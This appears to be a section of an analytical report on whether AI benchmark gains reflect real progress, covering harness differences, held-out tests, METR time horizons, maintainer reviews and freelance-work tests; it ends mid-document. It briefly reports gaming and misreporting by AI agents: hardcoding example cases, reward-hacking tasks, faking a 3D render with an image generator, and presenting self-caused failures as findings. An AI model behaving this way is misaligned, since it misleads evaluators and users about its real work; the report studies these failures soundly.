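Among recent headline scores, the harness made the largest difference on ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next and condenses old material when it runs out of room. According to The Decoder, the standard harness discards the reasoning after each action.

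Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI's table compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed Astra's different settings, which TNW admits it left out when it first reported the comparison. When both models used the standard harness, Astra scored 54.9 points higher than Sol instead of 92.1. TNW's title is therefore overstated, since about 60% of the gain remained.

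OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the standard harness made Sol look weaker than it was. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, wants to compare models without settings specific to one company. A customer who will use the adapter should care about the 99.9% score, but a researcher asking how much better Astra is than Sol needs two scores from the same harness.

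### Four launches in one week

Astra was one of four major releases in the first days of September 2026. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 long tasks, the companies reported 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

Judging by the figures in *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, DeepSWE scores in this range have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The gaps between the top three models would therefore be too small to rank them even if the companies had tested them in the same way. Fable scored 8 points below Muse Spark, which is too large a gap to be due to chance alone, but differences in settings could explain some of it.

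Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found that the companies had assembled their comparison tables from their own runs, public leaderboards and each other's announcements. As a result, the same rival model could have very different scores:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
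| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

OpenAI's footnotes partly explain the gap in the first row. According to them, Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading in OSWorld 2.0, whereas OpenAI used the official settings and only tasks that work offline for its table. Marie suspects that differences in harness, budget, scoring or benchmark version caused the other gaps.

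Opus 5 beats Sol on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, in all three tables. But a reader who took Sol's score from Meta and Opus 5's from Anthropic would put Sol 20 points ahead.

Quoting a rival's published score is acceptable, and it can be fairer than testing the rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. Marie complains that a company may tune the settings for its new model and then compare it with older or less carefully tuned results. Meta had tried to avoid this for an earlier model. Its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes using the highest reasoning effort for every model and, on many tests, the better of the score a rival reported and Meta's reproduction of it.

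Safety settings can affect results too. TechSpot reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive settings, scored 60.9%.

### Three remedies, partly adopted

When Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents five times each for *AI Agents That Matter*, many of the original scores were higher than the best rerun. They blame bugs and inconsistent test procedures, and note that the expense of running agents discourages researchers from repeating runs and reporting margins of error. The paper recommends standard settings, reporting cost alongside accuracy, and held-out tests that match what developers claim.

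Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* states standard settings for the company's own models: one attempt, no voting among several answers, and averages over repeated runs on small benchmarks. OpenAI reports the best effort level, which is further from the recommendation. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's public leaderboard runs every model four times in the same harness, at a stated effort level. It therefore offers a better comparison than the launch tables.

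Reporting cost makes it harder to pass off repeated attempts as a better design. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to publish token counts as well as dollar prices, so buyers can recalculate costs when prices change. According to Vellum, Google published a chart of DeepSWE accuracy against cost per task with Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI gave the time per task for one computer-use test, but its main results tables list only scores. HAL reports costs for every run, but Terminal-Bench 2.0's leaderboard does not, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes.

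The third remedy is the least common. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out test should differ from the material its developers have seen. They checked 33 agent benchmarks:

| What the agent should handle | What the test should hold out | Benchmarks that comply |
|---|---|---|
| One task in fixed conditions | New examples | 1 of 2 |
| One task in changing conditions | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
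| Any task in one field | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 3 |

Even these eight include benchmarks whose makers had only said they would add a held-out test. WebArena, a test of using websites, had no held-out test. Its top agent, STeP, scored 35.8% with the help of rules hand-written for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to find a user's profile on a copy of Reddit, it added a fixed ending to the web address. That rule would fail if the site changed its addresses and be useless on most other sites.

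Companies now use some tests with material that models are less likely to have seen in training. Google takes its ARC-AGI-2 scores from ARC Prize, which runs the test on a "semi-private" set, according to Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI built a hacking test for Astra from software weaknesses that were at most three months old. Both tests mostly use new examples of a familiar kind of task, so their scores can support a claim about that kind of task but not about everything an agent might do in the same field.

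## Whether gains hold on new and altered tests

A held-out test can also show how much of a past gain was real. Researchers can write a new version of an existing test, slightly change questions that may be in the models' training data, or use a model's scores on other benchmarks to predict its score on the test in question.

### A fresh copy of the test

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and others at Scale AI tested whether models had memorised GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones on measures such as the number of solution steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time scored nearly as well on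 the new problems as on the old ones.

Matching the difficulty of the new questions to the old ones was important because a lower score might otherwise only mean that the new questions are harder, as happened with the new ImageNet test set. A matched test like GSM1k can't detect the effect of training on similar problems, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, because that training would raise scores on GSM1k too.

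Benchmark makers can get a fresh test with less work by splitting their tasks in two before anyone tries to raise scores on them. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did this with five agent benchmarks, including BrowseComp (web research) and OSWorld. For each benchmark, the researchers gave coding agents a working agent to improve. The coding agents could rewrite parts of its code but not replace the model inside it, and they saw scores only on a set of development tasks. The researchers then ran the version with the best development score on held-out tasks from the same pool.

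On average, scores rose by 13.1 points on the development tasks and by 1.8 points on the held-out tasks, a retained gain of 0.14. A difference in difficulty can't explain much of the gap, since both sets of tasks came from the same pool.

Luck in picking the best version probably explains some of it. The benchmarks averaged only about 22 development tasks each, and a score near 50% on 22 pass-or-fail tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

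In 14 of the 25 runs, the coding agents also overfitted their changes to the tasks they could see. On PinchBench, two DeepSeek models added rules that used keywords to trigger ready-made instructions for the kinds of task they had seen. Their scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the development tasks, but both fell by about 15 points on the held-out tasks.

Automated climbing doesn't always end this way. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a search program that modifies a population of coding agents over ten generations. Its best agent solved 72.1% of tasks on SWE-bench, 3.2 points more than the best agent from a rival search method. When the researchers ran the selected agents five more times on a set of 60 tasks, the lead was 4.0 points, and the new method also led on three sets of held-out tasks. This is good evidence that the new search method is better than its rival, but it doesn't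 show how much of the total gain remained in these later tests.

### Two examples and a written brief

In another part of *AgentSWE*, coding agents had to build a new agent from scratch. Each coding agent received two example cases and a written description of what a customer wanted, such as an agent that translates scientific PDFs. It could submit versions and see their scores on the examples. The evaluators then froze the finished agent and ran it on six unseen cases.

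The scores measure how well the finished agent does its job, not the quality of its code. An AI judge grades the agent's work on each case from 0 to 100, using criteria taken from the written description. An agent that crashes, runs out of time or produces no readable output gets zero. In 11 of the 50 runs, the new agent scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development. On the unseen cases, these 11 agents averaged 9.9.

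Overfitting doesn't account for the whole 80-point difference. The two examples cover a small part of the description, and the unseen cases were designed to test other parts. A coding agent that built only what the examples required would therefore fail the unseen cases without having memorised anything. One agent did, however, write the two example cases directly into its program. Many of the new agents also didn't work. Of the attempts on unseen cases that the team traced across all the runs, 58% failed a basic check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

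Wang, Qian and colleagues then allowed two and a half times as long for each case and required the finished agent to leave a trace of its work. Average scores were 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases, so the gap shrank but remained large.

They also varied the number of examples on two of the tasks. Going from no examples to two raised the score on unseen cases by 34.3 points for translating PDFs and by 29.3 points for making slides, so climbing towards a few examples taught the coding agents something useful. Adding two more made no difference to the PDF agents, and the slide agents' average fell from 33.5 to 15.2. With only three runs per condition, that fall could be partly chance.

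These results come from particular models in particular harnesses, and they vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts to add the same feature to a tutoring agent. The study did not test GPT-6 Astra or other models of that generation.

### Small changes to known questions

Suppose a model has often seen a question about a bus that leaves with 12 passengers, lets five off and picks up eight. A researcher can change the numbers, turn the bus into a ferry, or mention that three passengers are wearing hats. A model that can work out the answer should still get it right after any of these changes. A model that has memorized the answer 15 will fail when the numbers change, and one that has learned to use every number in the question will wrongly include the three hats in its calculation.

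This check takes less work than writing a new test, and it tests nearly the same skill. Chen and colleagues did something similar for agents when they disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified. But a model that has learned a template for bus problems will pass every version of this one, so the check can't show whether the model would do well on other kinds of problem.

Changing a question can also make it harder in ways its author doesn't notice. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a test of 544 simple questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill. One question, for example, shows some coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, even though reviewers had checked that all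 four questions used the same logic. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

Such cases seem to have balanced out across the test. Among the 12 best models, the rate of consistently correct answers differed by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the originals were new too. The wrong answers are more informative about memory. In 8% of them, the model had answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed.

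### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* also checks whether a model gets a question right consistently. Each model answered every question six times, and the five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. For the same five models, the average was 85.8%.

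The lower figure mostly results from a small error rate compounding over many answers. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

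A better question for this report's purposes is whether newer models improved on the stricter measure as well. Points are misleading here. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by 7.7 points on single tries and by 24.0 points when all 16 answers had to be right, but that retained gain of 3.1 mainly reflects how errors add up. The share of failures that each newer model eliminated is a fairer comparison:

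| Older and newer model | Fewer failures on single tries | Fewer failures when all 16 must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 54% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 31% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 20% | 22% |

The gains held up by this measure. A small part of Fable's gain came from refusing fewer harmless questions, because the test counts those refusals as failures.

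Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at simple everyday requests. People working without calculators or other tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed every question that more than a quarter of people missed. Nobody measured how often a person would answer 16 in a row correctly.

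Consistency matters more for agents, since one mistake can ruin a long task. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both have an accuracy of 80%. If each attempts every task four times, the first solves 80 tasks on all four attempts, and the second about 41. A company could give the first agent those 80 tasks and stop checking its work on them.

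In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents' consistency between runs, and their ability to cope with small changes to a task, had improved more slowly than their accuracy. This doesn't conflict with the table above, because a model that makes fewer errors will get more runs of 16 right even if its remaining errors are as unpredictable as before. A real accuracy gain on an agent benchmark can therefore overstate how much less supervision the newer agent needs.

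### METR's longer tasks

A harder test can also check whether an old trend holds. METR needed one because the best models could already do most of its tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra, who works at METR, described its software tasks as nearly saturated. Cotra estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

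METR had already revised the tasks once that year, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53 others, as *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. It generally changed or removed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a model could easily reward-hack it. If earlier gains had depended on those flaws, they should have been smaller on the revised tasks. Time horizons grow exponentially, so the table counts the gains in doublings.

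| Older and newer model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.4 to 289 minutes (5.7 doublings) | 3.5 to 320 minutes (6.5 doublings) | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 138 to 289 minutes (1.1 doublings) | 214 to 320 minutes (0.6 doublings) | 0.54 |

The long-run gain was slightly larger on the revised set. The recent gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 shrank by almost half, but the margins of error for these two models are so wide that the change means little. The revised set is also far from an independent test, because most of its tasks were in the original.

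In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people much longer, and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. If models had only learned the peculiarities of the old tasks, they should have done much worse on the new ones.

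The exact number of hours is less reliable than the trend. It can change greatly depending on how evaluators treat cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also relies on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. Of the 31 tasks in the January set rated at eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the times people took on tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

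The doubling time is stable because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and a model with four times its predecessor's horizon still has four times. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible source of such an error, that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to check.

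Some doublings of a model's time horizon may be easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's 228 revised tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons was probably less impressive than it looked. Today's leading models passed that range long ago, so it can't explain their recent gains.

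Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff graded the designs. METR considers the results borderline useful, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the staff found none of the designs useful. It adds that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, according to Kinniment and colleagues, but a time horizon of 27 hours does not apply to those tasks.

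This difference fits how developers train agents, since a program can grade a bug fix much more easily than a research idea. The gains on METR's longer software tasks are good evidence that agents are skilled at software work, but much weaker evidence that they can decide well what software to write.

### Predicting one score from the others

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so researchers can often summarise many scores with a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, does this for dozens of benchmarks. It borrows its method from the statistics of school exams, where pupils may sit different papers. The index assumes that

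expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together. It can then compare two models that took different benchmarks, as long as other models connect those benchmarks.

Suppose that a is 1 for three benchmarks, whose difficulties are 2, 3 and 2.5. A model scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second. Both results imply a capability of 3, so the model should score about 62% on the third. If its developer reports 85% instead, the developer may have trained heavily for that benchmark, or the model may have found the answers. Poolside's team reasoned the same way, though informally, when its model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped and its other scores didn't.

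An unexpected score can also reflect a real strength. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Hydrogen beat GPT-6.1 Terra on mathematical and algorithmic questions by 93.3% to 86.6%, but lost on questions about images by 47.9% to 71.4%. No one could predict both results from a single capability number for each model. A surprising score is therefore a good reason to check the run records for gaming, but not proof of it.

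The index also doesn't measure how large an improvement is in absolute terms. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so we can trust the order of the models more than the distances between them.

### When tests agree for the wrong reason

Agreement between benchmarks supports the view that progress is real, because most ways of gaming benchmarks raise scores on only one or a few. For example, a leaked fix for a bug in Django doesn't help an agent use a website. Luck is also unlikely to explain the agreement, since a lucky score on one test doesn't make a lucky score on the next more likely.

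This argument depends on the tests having separate flaws. Suppose each benchmark's score for a model has an error with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the errors on nine benchmarks are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 2 points. If shared flaws give the errors a correlation of 0.5, the average's standard deviation is 4.5 points, and even a thousand benchmarks would only reduce it to 4.2.

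Benchmarks probably share errors, because labs work to raise their scores on dozens of tests at once and many tests have question formats or grading flaws in common. If a developer's training raises every score by a similar amount, the scores will still agree with each other, and the Epoch Capabilities Index will count the whole increase as capability.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing tests that differ in format, source and grader, and by including some that developers didn't know about when they trained the model. The new, much longer METR tasks partly meet this standard, but most of the evidence for rapid growth still comes from software tasks with checkable answers, the kind developers find easiest to train for.

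Predictions from benchmark scores may go wrong for the same reason. Some forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the METR time horizon of models that METR hasn't tested. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these estimates with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their internal AI research. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies measured different tasks in different ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to inflated benchmarks. But the forecasters had assumed that scores on tidy, checkable tasks would predict a model's performance on messy research projects, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind could not have tested that assumption.

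## Whether gains show up in real work

Even for a new or well-guarded benchmark, someone chose the tasks because they could be scored. Another way to check progress is to ask the people who would use an agent's work whether they would accept it and whether the agent helps them get more done.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether programmers would accept the code that earns agents their scores on SWE-bench Verified. It hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and the other two on Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (code changes) by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The newest of the five were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now more than a year old.

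METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It asked them to review as usual but to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. It counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. To check this rule, the maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found a valid fix for only one task. OpenAI's audit found far more tests that reject correct code, but OpenAI had selected the hardest tasks for it.

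Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would accept its patches on 24%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 24/68, or 35%. The adjustment reduces the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate from 36 points to 25.

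On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style, but rejected others because they broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the bug. The adjustment could slightly understate the agents' acceptance rates, because maintainers may have recognised human patches that were already in their projects, which would make the 68% too high.

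A gap of this kind means the score overstates how much usable code an agent writes, but whether progress was real depends on how the gap changed over time. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is hardly evidence either way. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score. Acceptance would also rise more slowly than the score if maintainers accepted half of passing patches every year, because a 20-point rise in the score would then raise acceptance by only 10 points.

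METR also converted the results into time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

From the first model to the last, the horizon doubled 3.6 times when measured by the tests and twice when measured by the maintainers' decisions, a retained gain of 0.55. If the comparison stopped at GPT-5, the retained gain would be zero. METR considers only the difference in level between the two measures reliable, and warns against drawing conclusions from the trend.

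It also warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected patch. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. OpenAI has since run GPT-6 Astra on one coding benchmark with a prompt that tells it to follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code".

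### Whether developers work faster

An agent's patch can be useful even if a programmer has to repair it, so METR has also measured how long people take to finish their work. In a 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers did some of their own tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it made them faster, according to METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025). At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. On a small set of tasks from the trial, an agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review.

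That result describes early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their projects very well, and it is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up. But METR no longer trusts the method, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to save them a lot of time.

Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, only the other five are measured, and the measured saving is zero. For this reason, METR thinks the real speed-up was larger than its raw data showed.

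Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. If three agents work in parallel and each takes two hours on a job that a person could do in one, every job looks slower, but all three are done in two hours instead of three. METR is now exploring other measures, such as using coding agents' records to estimate the time saved.

The 2025 trial is still a good reason to be careful with developers' own impressions. Counting their output is not much more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but adds that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

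### Paid and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on freelance work such as floor plans, animations, 3D models and web applications. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

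Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) gives these rates. The last column converts them into numbers of projects.

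| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newest three models had a stronger harness than the earlier ones. They could use over 30 professional programs for up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would until it approved the work or the budget ran out. So some of the rise from 2.5% probably came from the harness. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had the new harness, so the rise from 20 projects to 38 between them is better evidence that the model itself improved. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, at $150 a project, but its tokens also cost more.

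Hiring people to grade every project is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four earlier models, to which human evaluators had given an average rate of 3.3%, and then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

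The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but overstated their gains over the earlier models. Under human grading, GPT-5.5's gain was about 20% of what the AI judge reported, and Opus 4.8's was about 30%.

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. It was supposed to render the picture from its 3D model, but that model was malformed and had no textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at operating 3D software. A developer who optimized an agent for an AI judge's scores could easily end up with one that produces more convincing fakes.

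GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, gives much higher figures. According to Epoch AI, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the work produced is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation. An expert in the field ranks two pieces of work without knowing which is the model's. In updated results, the top model won or tied about 74% of the time. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

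Part of the contrast with the RLI comes from the kind of work, since GDPval has more office documents and less animation or 3D design. Presentation may also matter, because *GDPval* (2025) acknowledges that its graders often consider style, format and appearance as well as correctness. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The text and slide tasks were different jobs, so the gap doesn't prove that graders rewarded appearance, and a client may reasonably want slides that look good. But the gap is a reason to be cautious about an average win rate.

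Both tests leave out much of a job, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could do all of it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. At work, somebody first has to find out what the client wants and which files matter.

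Epoch AI tried to include more of this by testing models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Their work on every task would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

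The 65% makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. Staff now partly automate that task. If a test drops every task that models master, it will keep showing failure even as models take over more of the work. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which lead its Capabilities Index.

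### New results with no answer to copy

The best evidence that models have improved comes from mathematics, where they have helped solve previously unsolved problems, whose proofs they could not have memorized or looked up.

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. In the other result, on unusually large gaps, Astra improved part of a bound that had not changed in more than 80 years. OpenAI released both proofs, so mathematicians can check them without trusting the company.

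Astra also discovered and exploited two previously unknown software vulnerabilities while OpenAI was testing it on vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models have only learned to repeat familiar answers. They also avoid the problem of lucky best scores, because a proof is just as good after a hundred attempts as after one, even though the extra attempts cost more to run.

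Automatic checking limits what the results show about other work. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a program that checks every step of a formal proof can identify it. An agent that wrote a good business plan 1% of the time would be nearly useless, because someone would have to read about 100 plans on average to find a good one.

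Automatic checking also makes mathematics, like bug fixing, unusually easy to train for. So the new theorems aren't evidence of how well an agent plans a project or notices that its experiment has failed. They also don't validate any particular benchmark score, because a model that finds a new proof could still have solved a benchmark's Django bug by looking up the fix.

OpenAI says only that Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186, so we can't tell how much of that work people did. Even when a computer checks a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because an agent rewarded for passing the checker could gain by proving something easier. Independent checks and other mathematicians' attention make such a mistake very unlikely for a famous problem, but a routine proof that nobody reads has less protection.

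### Acceleration at Anthropic

If agents have become useful for research, AI companies should be improving their models faster. METR examined this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

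METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Much of the published evidence again comes from benchmarks. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

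The index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to a reference page on Epoch AI. Answers to private tests are less likely to leak onto the web, but the company can still tune its models to them, and outsiders can't check whether it has. If Anthropic had started to tune its models more closely to those tests in late 2025, the index would have shown an acceleration even without faster progress. Distances on the index's scale are also uncertain, so steady progress could look like acceleration.

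METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't judge it. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

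Mowshowitz's better point is that Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. One could still argue this from released models alone, and outsiders can't test the unreleased ones.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Its judgement deserves some weight, especially because it saw data that no other outsider has seen. But its assessment can't independently confirm that benchmark gains are real, because so much of its public evidence consists of benchmark gains. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the main finding but doubts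 how far it applies to complex work without clear answers.

### Slow economic effects

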